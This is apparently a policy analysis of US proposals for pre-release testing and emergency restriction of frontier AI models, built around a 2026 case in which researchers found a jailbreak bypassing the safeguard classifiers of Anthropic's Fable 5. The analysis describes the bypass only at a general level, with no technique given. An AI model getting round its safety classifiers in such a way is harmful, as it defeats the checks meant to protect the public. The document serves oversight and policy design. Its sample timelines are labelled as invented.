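The Senate draft would let the government block certain models before anyone could use them. It would also impose a "duty of care", requiring developers to design models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The commerce secretary could ask for proof that a company was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). A company could challenge a block in federal court. The senators had not settled how much power officials would have.

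The strongest argument for a power to block releases is that nobody can recall published weights. Supporters can also cite the summer's break-ins as evidence that companies do not fully control their models. ARI argues in its letter that models need more examination before deployment. Opponents worry about delay, which a vague duty of care could make hard to predict. Officials who can demand proof of "reasonable steps" can keep asking questions, much as Team Telecom did before its deadline began to run.

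Warner's July bill takes a middle position. The NSA would see every covered model before release, but it could only offer advice. A company that refused access would face a fine of at least $100,000 a day, after a warning and seven days to comply. King & Spalding criticises the bill for leaving open what happens if the NSA is still testing when the 21 days end. This omission could help developers, because the bill doesn't require them to wait for the results before launching. A developer that knew its model was covered could calculate its earliest lawful launch date from the day it gave access, which it cannot do under the August framework.

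The bill's weakness is that it would give the NSA no power to stop a launch, even if the agency found a serious danger on day 20. Officials would then turn to export controls or a phone call, as they did in June.

The FRONTIER Act has no routine review before release, but it allows an emergency order at any stage, including during training. Developers must also publish a report on each new model by the day they release it. Most launches would go ahead without delay, and officials could still stop an exceptional one. To do so, they would have to learn of the danger in time, and they might not if the developer's own tests missed it. The LessWrong post criticizes the bill for giving officials a lot of information but letting them act only on very large events. A model that helped criminals steal $200 million from a bank would fall below the bill's threshold.

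### Export controls as a second route

Lieu's Kill Switch Act would add a second power to intervene without removing the one used in June. The bill does not mention export controls, so Commerce could still send a letter when Homeland Security had no grounds for an order. Lieu nonetheless presents the bill as a replacement for improvisation. He calls the June order a "blunt trade instrument never designed for AI emergencies" and complains that officials had no graduated options.

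Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would make its procedure the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A restriction that ignored the procedure would be unenforceable, and the developer could ask the federal district court in Washington to declare it so. The clause covers any action whose "purpose or effect" is to limit a model's use or attach conditions to it, so it might cover an informal request like the one OpenAI received. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes the clause in similarly broad terms.

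Nvidia's experience with the H20 chip is the best argument for such a clause, because officials restricted the chip by letter even though it met the published limits. Officials who value the threat of export controls, such as Emil Michael, would presumably resist losing it. They could also fairly argue that some dangers fall short of a catastrophe but still justify keeping a model from a foreign army.

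That argument also exposes a gap in the clause, which applies only when officials act "in whole or in substantial part" because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials who cited spying, or harm below $1 billion, could argue that the clause did not apply, so they would have more freedom when they claimed a smaller danger. The sponsors could close the gap by applying section 8 to any order that withdraws a model from general use, whatever reason officials give, while leaving BIS to handle ordinary licences for sending weights abroad.

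The Remote Access Security Act, by contrast, would give BIS clearer authority over foreign use of hosted technology. If Congress passed both bills without reconciling them, developers would have a better procedure for catastrophic risks but would face a stronger export control law for everything else.

### The dispute over state laws

Disagreement over whether to override state laws could stop a bill whose emergency procedure nearly everyone accepts. The June draft would have barred states for three years from regulating model development. Brad Carson, ARI's president, called this a "generational mistake" that would make federal rules a limit on state laws rather than a minimum. Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called overriding state laws a "non-starter".

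Many in the industry support a federal override of state laws so that developers can follow one set of rules. Trahan's office argued that the federal government could better implement the transparency and audit standards in California, New York and Illinois. The FRONTIER Act overrides fewer kinds of state law than the draft, and it lets state attorneys general enforce many of the federal duties. But it drops the draft's three-year limit on the override, so the override would last until Congress ended it.

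A state law requiring a safety report does not affect whether the federal government can withdraw a model overnight. Congress could therefore pass the emergency procedure without preempting state laws, though companies would then lose the preemption that many of them want in return for accepting audits.

### What each bill would have changed on 12 June

The Great American AI Act draft would probably not have changed the outcome. Anthropic would have published a safety report before launching Fable 5, but Commerce could still have sent its letter.

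Warner's July bill would have given the NSA access to Fable 5 by 19 May, three weeks before the launch, and officials might have found the bypass themselves. But by Anthropic's account, the government had already helped test the safeguards for weeks, so an earlier start might not have made much difference. Nothing in King & Spalding's description of the bill would have prevented the letter that came afterwards.

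Homeland Security probably could not have used the Kill Switch Act. Amazon's researchers found the bypass by testing the model, and the bill excludes structured testing. Even if a China-linked group had used the bypass, as officials reportedly suspected, the group would have been directing the model rather than losing control of it. Officials would have needed evidence of a major loss or of the model acting on its own.

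The effect of the Senate draft depends on text that nobody has published. A power to block releases might not have covered Anthropic's model, which had already been on sale for three days. If it had, the promised right to challenge a block in federal court would have given Anthropic a clearer route to judicial review than export control law did.

The FRONTIER Act would have changed the most, if Lutnick had based his order on the danger of the jailbreak. He would have had to name that danger in it and explain in writing why he could not wait for a reply. The bill allows an order to depend on "specified safeguards", so he could have let Fable 5 return as soon as a classifier blocked the technique, which is roughly what David Sacks said the government wanted. The order could also have covered users of every nationality, so Anthropic would not have had to work out which users were foreign.

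Fable 5 might still have gone offline that night, because a provisional order requires only a preliminary determination. If Anthropic had requested a hearing at once, Lutnick would have had until 12 July to decide. The actual ban ended on 30 June, so the company might have had its model back before it received a ruling. At the hearing, it could have argued that a bypass exposing minor, known flaws fell far short of $1 billion of damage. Its evidence that other models could do the same would have helped less than it might expect, because the bill exempts information available elsewhere only if the source is something "other than a foundation model".

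Lutnick could also have sent the same letter he did, which never mentioned a jailbreak. Anthropic would then have had to persuade a judge that the jailbreak was a substantial part of the real reason for the letter, and that officials had seen it as a catastrophic risk. Sacks's post the next day about the "operability of a cyber weapon" would have been Anthropic's best evidence.

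## Writing the procedure: coverage, evidence, deadlines, remedies and appeal

A law on model releases has to specify which models it covers, who tests them and who decides, what evidence justifies a restriction, how long each step can take, what officials can order, and how a developer can challenge the order. It also needs separate rules for emergencies, when officials may have to act before they have finished testing. The published proposals differ most on whether the government should be able to stop a launch at all.

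### Proposals from Rasser, Conner and Amodei

Rasser treats testing models and acting on the results as separate problems. If Congress creates only a testing agency, officials who find a danger will still use export controls. If it grants only the power to restrict models, they may act on unchecked claims. His agency would review each covered model for 30 days before release, with outside validation and written findings. The government would carry the burden of proof, and its orders would lapse if officials missed a deadline. To protect the agency from pressure, he would give its leaders fixed, staggered terms and fund it through Congress instead of industry fees.

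Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress proposes a simpler process, in which the executive branch could restrict a model temporarily, subject to compulsory disclosure, court review and possibly an override by Congress. These conditions would apply whatever legal authority officials used, so they would also cover an export control letter. Conner worries most about favouritism. In one of his examples, an administration secretly gives the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election but not its Democratic counterpart. He doesn't propose deadlines or a standard of evidence. A congressional override would be a weak check on its own, because Congress would normally need enough votes to overcome a veto.

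Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which he published on 10 June, two days before the order against his company. He wants qualified third parties to test models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release if the tests showed unacceptable risks, with protections against political favouritism.

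Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), which came out with the essay, offers several ways to limit that power. One option would let the agency act only on four violations:

- The developer has not published the required reports.
- The evaluator is unqualified or has a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
- An assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the model's safeguards.

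Congress could bar officials from acting on their own view of the danger. Amazon's report could not then have justified an order unless an evaluator or Anthropic had reached the same conclusion. This limit would protect developers from hasty officials, but it would also stop officials from acting on good intelligence that no evaluator had seen. Another option would require officials to hold equally capable models to the same standard.

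Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its dominance. Anthropic's proposal partly addresses this by exempting developers that earn less than $500 million a year from AI and spend less than $1 billion on research. A company that grew past either limit would still face the full cost of compliance just as it began to compete with Anthropic.

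OpenAI's blueprint from the same month would require testing but let the developer decide whether to launch. CAISI would evaluate the most capable models and recommend fixes, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, calls this "a well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement". She thinks it would work for most risks but not for the worst, since neither publicity nor a later lawsuit can undo a catastrophe.

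### Critics who want no approval power

The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) argues that models resemble software or publishing more than medicines, and that the United States normally punishes harmful speech afterwards instead of requiring approval in advance. It adds that even the narrow system for reviewing books by former security officials has led to years of disputes over delays.

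*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* puts the useful life of many models at 10 to 15 months, so a slow approval could use up much of it. A 30-day wait would take up 7% to 10% of that life, or 2% to 3% if the developer would have spent 20 of those days testing with partners anyway. Delay is therefore a strong objection to a six-month review but a fairly weak one to a review that reliably ends in 30 days.

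AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* argues that a government certificate would give at most a false sense of security, because developers can't predict or eliminate their own models' errors. Officials could therefore report which dangers they tested for and that they found no grounds for a restriction, without calling the model safe.

The Cato Institute (2026) expects officials to use an approval power to punish companies they dislike. That is a serious risk, but officials can already restrict models by letter, and they would keep that power if Congress passed no law. Eliminating approval power entirely would require Congress to forbid Commerce from using export controls against hosted models. Officials would then have no clear legal way to stop a dangerous model quickly, which is probably why few politicians propose it.

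### Which models the law covers

Lawmakers can define coverage by the computing used in training, a test of what the model can do, or both. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) would cover developers that train a model with at least 10^26 operations and spend at least $100 million a year on training. Anthropic combines a lower threshold of 10^25 operations with its tests of company size.

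As with the EU's threshold, a developer can tell early whether the law applies. But De Mooy warns that developers can plan their training to stay just under a threshold, and that adjustments after training can give a model new abilities with too little computing power to cross it. She would use a computing threshold only as a first screen, alongside tests for dangerous abilities.

A classified benchmark is harder to game than a public threshold, but on its own it leaves developers unsure whether to submit their models. The two work better in sequence. Every model above a public threshold could get a five-day classified test, and only models that did well on it would face the rest of a 30-day review. Developers would then know from the threshold whether to submit a model, and the classified test would determine whether they waited five days or 30.

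Officials should suspect that the screen is too high if several companies train models just below it, or if a model outside it matches one inside. A screen that is too low would lead to many reviews that find nothing. Anthropic and Americans for Responsible Innovation want the government to revisit the threshold regularly.

### Who tests and who decides

CAISI is the obvious tester, but it is small. Rasser says it has about 30 staff and has received about $30 million in total since 2024, roughly a tenth of what its British counterpart spends. He cites an estimate that a properly equipped CAISI would need about $84 million a year.

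*Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) compares CAISI with licensed private verifiers. CAISI can use classified information more easily, but government agencies can be slow and the White House can interfere with them. Private firms might be faster and less exposed to political pressure, but the companies they examine would pay them.

Khan questions whether the country needs a private market for assessments yet. Governments usually license outside assessors when there is too much work to do themselves, and there are only about five frontier developers. Americans for Responsible Innovation would start with government examiners and bring in private firms only as they proved their ability. Developers' fees would go through a government-run fund. Anthropic suggests assigning highly rated evaluators at random, so that developers can't choose a lenient one. Government testing seems the better starting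 point as long as Congress pays for it.

The official who decides whether to intervene should not also test the model. A cabinet secretary is accountable to the president and can act quickly, but has political reasons to favour or punish a company. An agency head with a fixed term is better protected from political pressure, but only while courts enforce limits on the president's power to fire such officials. The testers could send their finding to both the official and the developer before the decision. An official who overruled the finding would then have to explain why in writing.

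Frequent overruling would suggest that politics was driving decisions. With private evaluators, the warning signs would be evaluators that never find a problem, or developers that switch evaluators after a critical report.

### What evidence justifies a restriction

Two checks would have helped in June. The first is independent reproduction, in which testers follow the written instructions to see whether they get the same result. This matters most when the claim comes from a competitor, and Amazon was partly one. The second is to give the same task to models already on sale, as Anthropic did after the order.

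When comparing models, testers should record success rates and costs, because a weak model that succeeds once in 100 attempts is less useful to an attacker than a strong one that succeeds every time. The baseline also rises with every release. If each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, none may ever fail the comparison, even though the total change over two years is large. Testers could limit this by also comparing each model with a fixed reference model from an earlier year.

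Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a way to score jailbreaks. The score would depend on how much more a jailbreak lets a user do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use and how easily people can find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on the first two criteria, but the public evidence is not enough to score it on the other two. Congress could adopt these criteria, but government testers should do the scoring, because developers have an interest in low scores.

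A stricter test of evidence prevents needless restrictions but lets more real dangers through. Suppose officials receive 100 reports of bypasses, of which five are truly dangerous. These figures are invented:

| Officials restrict a model when | Dangerous bypasses stopped, out of 5 | Harmless bypasses restricted, out of 95 |
|---|---|---|
| They receive a credible report | 5 | 95 |
| Testers also reproduce the result | 5 | 60 |
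| Testers also find that public models can't do the same | 4 | 10 |

Adding the comparison avoids 50 needless restrictions but misses one dangerous bypass. If each restriction costs the developer $380 million, as in the earlier example of an 18-day shutdown, avoiding 50 of them saves $19 billion, so the stricter test is worthwhile unless the missed bypass would do more damage than that. If each restriction lasts three days and costs $30 million in sales, the break-even figure drops to $1.5 billion.

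Officials can therefore justify a short order on weaker evidence than a long one. A credible written report might be enough for a three-day order, but a longer order should require both checks. If nearly all short orders end without a confirmed danger, officials are acting on evidence that is too weak. If attackers use a bypass that officials had dismissed, that would suggest the evidence standard is too strict.

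### When the clock starts and what happens when it runs out

Earlier reviews of foreign investments and telecom licences suggest that the review period should start when the developer submits its model, not when officials decide that its answers are complete. The proposals differ more about what should happen if a deadline is missed.

De Mooy wants the model to go on sale when the review deadline passes, unless officials invoke a specific legal power and explain why. OpenAI would also let the developer launch without penalty. Khan objects that when the agency is busy and short of testers, this rule would release models nobody had finished examining. She suggests a time-limited extension instead. Americans for Responsible Innovation would go further when officials and a developer disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, halting the work until they resolve the dispute. The developer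 would then have a strong reason to settle, though officials would have little reason to hurry.

For hosted models, it seems reasonable to let the launch go ahead by default when the testing deadline passes, with one short extension allowed. Testers could get 15 more days if they named the test they had not finished, so no developer would wait more than 45 days. The government would still risk letting a dangerous model launch when time ran out, but it could withdraw the model if testers found a danger later.

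Lawmakers could spot problems with the deadlines in the agency's own figures. If most reviews are extended, the real deadline is 45 days. If developers often withdraw and resubmit just before day 30, officials may be pressing them to do so to restart the review period. Repeated launches by default would mean the agency has too few testers.

### Remedies short of withdrawal

In June, officials saw few options between doing nothing and forcing two models offline. Rasser proposes four levels of response. The last column illustrates how they could apply to Fable 5.

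| Finding | Rasser's response | Possible order for Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow jailbreak | A fix and monitoring | Block the technique while the model stays on sale |
| Moderate help for people who misuse the model | Conditions on use, narrower access and more logging | Limit cybersecurity work to verified accounts |
| A high-risk ability behind safeguards that users can bypass | Temporary restrictions, controlled access and required fixes | Limit the model to trusted partners until testers approve a fix |
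| An acute threat to national security | An emergency order and classified review | Withdraw the model |

Some bypasses may not need an order. Anthropic says it set Fable 5's classifiers to block many harmless requests as a safety margin around the dangerous ones, so a user who bypasses them may not gain anything dangerous. Fixes can also disrupt legitimate work. For example, the classifier that ended the June dispute also blocks more ordinary coding work. The official who orders a fix would not experience that disruption, so the order should estimate it.

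The law could require officials to choose the mildest step that would contain the danger. De Mooy would add a closed list of outcomes, so officials could not invent new conditions. Without such a list, a developer might accept almost any demand to avoid having its model withdrawn. Conditions unrelated to the original finding, or that remain after testers have approved a fix, would be evidence of such pressure.

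### Reasons, appeal and reports to Congress

De Mooy wants officials to give a developer the evidence, the reasoning and the standard they applied, with only narrow redactions for national security. They would also have to state how the developer could get the restriction lifted. She would let the developer appeal to another government authority. That authority could have technical staff and decide quickly, but it would still belong to the government that issued the order. Judges are more independent but know less about models. A developer could use both, with a technical panel reviewing the tests and a court checking that officials had followed the law.

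A right of appeal is of little use if companies are afraid to use it. If many developers accepted conditions and none ever appealed, officials might always have been reasonable, but more likely the companies feared the consequences. Giving reasons is also of little use if officials send every company the same paragraph, because the developer then learns no more than Anthropic did from Lutnick's letter.

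The House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would make the commerce secretary send each emergency order to congressional committees within three days, unclassified as far as practicable, with secret material in an annex. De Mooy also proposes publishing yearly figures on how many models officials reviewed, how long the reviews took and what officials decided. If the agency failed to report, it would have to notify an inspector general or Congress, and continued failure would trigger an end date for the whole system.

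Americans for Responsible Innovation would have its system expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. This addresses the worry that temporary powers become permanent, though nine years is long in a field where models last about a year. An earlier date would force Congress to review the results sooner, but the protections for developers might also lapse if Congress failed to act.

### The emergency order

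An interim order is a temporary restriction that lapses unless the government justifies renewing it. Because it comes before full testing, it needs tighter limits than an ordinary decision.

Americans for Responsible Innovation would let only senior officials in named offices sign an order, with advice from technical staff. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could sign one on his own authority. Requiring signatures from both a senior official and the head of the testing body would make it harder to use an order for political ends. But it would also let one cautious or unavailable person block an urgent order, so the law would need to name deputies.

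Rasser and Americans for Responsible Innovation both propose a 72-hour limit, but at different stages. Under Rasser's plan, the agency has up to 72 hours to check a claim before it issues a temporary order, followed by a written determination within 30 days. A dangerous model could stay on sale for three days during that check. Under the Americans for Responsible Innovation plan, the order takes effect immediately and lapses after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it. This removes the delay but could restrict a harmless model for three days.

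The two ideas fit together if officials sign the order first and check the claim during the 72 hours. Rasser thinks three days is enough because testers would be checking one specific claim against results they already had from the pre-release review. That seems plausible for a model they have examined, but much less so for one they haven't.

Americans for Responsible Innovation would require "substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm" to extend the order. The order would stay in force while the court considered it, but would lapse after a fixed period if the court had not ruled. This is much stricter than the FRONTIER Act, which would allow up to 45 days before most court challenges. The House bill does include a useful rule that the group's plan lacks, which forbids a second provisional order against the same activity unless the facts are materially different. Without that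 rule, officials could let an order lapse and issue a new one the next day.

Developers should be able to respond to classified evidence against them. Besides giving the developer an unclassified summary and the judge the full file, officials could let lawyers or engineers with security clearances see more on the developer's behalf. If the summary were too vague to answer, the judge could order a better one or give the secret evidence less weight. This would discourage officials from classifying material just to win, though a judge might be reluctant to second-guess them. If orders repeatedly relied on secret evidence that no outside expert could examine, Congress would have reason to review the power to issue them.

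### The June case under a sample procedure

The rules below are illustrative. They combine parts of these proposals with some invented deadlines:

- Officials send the developer the report and their specific concern within four hours of receiving a credible claim.
- A senior official can then sign an interim order, using the mildest step that would contain the danger.
- The order lapses after 72 hours unless testers have completed both evidence checks and officials have asked a judge to extend it.
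- The judge has seven days to rule, and the order lapses if there is no ruling.
- An extended order ends 30 days after officials first signed it. A renewal requires fresh evidence and another ruling.
- Testers have five days to check a fix, unless the judge gives them longer.

The first two columns of outcomes are invented. They assume officials received Amazon's report at 8 p.m. on 11 June, because the exact time is not public.

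| Time | If testers refute the danger | If testers confirm it | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday 11 June, 8 p.m. (hour 0) | Officials log the report | The same | Amazon called officials that evening |
| Midnight (hour 4) | Anthropic receives the report and the concern in writing | The same | Anthropic had no written explanation |
| Friday 12 June, 5 p.m. (hour 21) | An interim order makes Fable 5 pass all cybersecurity requests to an older model | The same | Commerce banned foreign access, and both models went offline for everyone |
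| Monday 15 June, 5 p.m. (hour 93) | Weaker public models can do the same, so the order lapses | The bypass gives attackers broad new abilities. Officials limit Fable 5 to trusted partners and go to court | Both models were offline |
| Monday 22 June | Officials have published their reasons | The judge extends the order | Both models were offline |
| Thursday 25 June | No restriction | Anthropic submits a new classifier | Commerce eased the ban on Mythos 5 the next day |
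| Tuesday 30 June | No restriction | Testers approve the fix, and Fable 5 returns | Commerce withdrew the controls |
| Length of the restriction | 3 days, on cybersecurity work only | 18 days: 3 partial and 15 for the general public | 18 days |

If testers had refuted the danger, the procedure would have let Anthropic keep selling Fable 5 to its customers, and the limit on the model's cybersecurity work would have ended after a weekend. This outcome depends on testers finishing in 72 hours. Anthropic published its own comparison 18 days after the order, although it was also negotiating with officials and training a classifier during that time.

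If testers had confirmed the danger, the restriction could have lasted as long as the real one did, because a fixed procedure can't make engineers repair a model faster. But vetted users would have kept access to Mythos 5 throughout, Anthropic would have known what to fix from the first night, and a judge would have examined the evidence by day 10.

In this run, the milder first step might have left attackers able to bypass Anthropic's filter for three more days, unless Anthropic could quickly widen it. Anthropic already had a way to send blocked Fable 5 requests to an older model, but Amazon had found a way round the filter that picks out those requests. An official who doubted that the filter would hold could limit the model to verified accounts on the first night, and would have to say why in the order.

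A worse outcome is possible if the danger is real but testers need 10 days to prove it. The order would lapse on Monday, and the model would return with the question unsettled. Congress could reduce this risk by letting a judge grant one extra week for unfinished tests, but that would prolong the restriction in cases that turned out to be harmless.

### A model that nobody can recall

The same steps would do little once a developer had published a model's weights. Suppose an open model as capable as Fable 5 came out on 9 June and officials received the report two days later. They could stop further downloads but not recall the copies already made. A new classifier would not help either, because users could run the model without it.

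If testers refuted the danger, the order would lapse after three days and do little harm. If they confirmed it, the judge could extend the order until July, but the copies would still exist. Officials could then only warn likely targets and help them fix their software. Khan points out that reporting rules also work badly for published weights, since a developer can't see what people do with them.

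The decision therefore needs to come before publication. A developer that wanted to publish on 9 June would submit the weights by 10 May. Testers would have to examine the model without its safeguards and try training it further, since anyone who downloaded it could do the same. The developer could publish on schedule unless the testers found a serious danger. In that case, officials would have to go to court before the deadline, and the developer could offer hosted access in the meantime.

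Letting a model launch by default when its review is unfinished is acceptable only for hosted models, which officials can still withdraw. For open models above the threshold, the law could instead allow one 30-day extension with a judge's approval, which would move the deadline to 9 July. Publishing weights for study also has a stronger claim to protection as speech than selling hosted access, so the judge should hear the developer before granting the extension.

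A drafter could also let developers publish in stages, first offering a hosted version and releasing the weights a month later. This would reveal some jailbreaks while officials could still act. It wouldn't show what people could do by retraining the model, and it would favour companies that can afford to run a hosted service.

In *Locked Down*, Leicht doubts that governments will tolerate the wide spread of highly capable models. He notes that Anthropic had to work hard to explain its classifier before officials accepted even Fable 5, which he considers relatively harmless. The developer of an open model would have no comparable safeguard to show them. But an American law could not stop a Chinese developer from publishing a similar model abroad. Once a similar model was available, an order against the American one would prevent less harm, and testers comparing the two would have to take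 that into account.

### Which mistakes each design makes more likely

Every choice in the procedure trades the risk of holding back a safe model against the risk of letting a dangerous one through. The choices also affect one another. Letting officials act on a single report is fairly safe if the order lapses in 72 hours, but not if it can last 45 days. Allowing a model to launch by default when the agency misses its deadline is reasonable if the agency is well staffed, but reckless if it has only 30 people. If officials can only withdraw a model completely, they may overreact to a small problem or hesitate over a serious one. Giving them a range of remedies makes both mistakes less likely.

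| Choice | Design more likely to hold back a safe model | Design more likely to let a dangerous model through |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | A low computing threshold with a full review for every model | A high computing threshold and no test of abilities |
| Testing and decision | A political official who can ignore the testers | Private evaluators whom developers choose and pay |
| Evidence | One unconfirmed report is enough | Officials must always show that no public model can do the same |
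| Missed deadline | The model waits until officials finish | The model launches, even if its weights can't be recalled |
| Remedies | Officials can only withdraw the model | Officials can only recommend a fix |
| Appeal | No court review until a final order | An appeal suspends the order automatically |
| Emergency order | Officials can renew it without new evidence | It lapses after 72 hours even if a judge sees good reason to finish the tests |
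| No approval power | Officials may still use informal pressure | Nobody can stop a launch before harm occurs |
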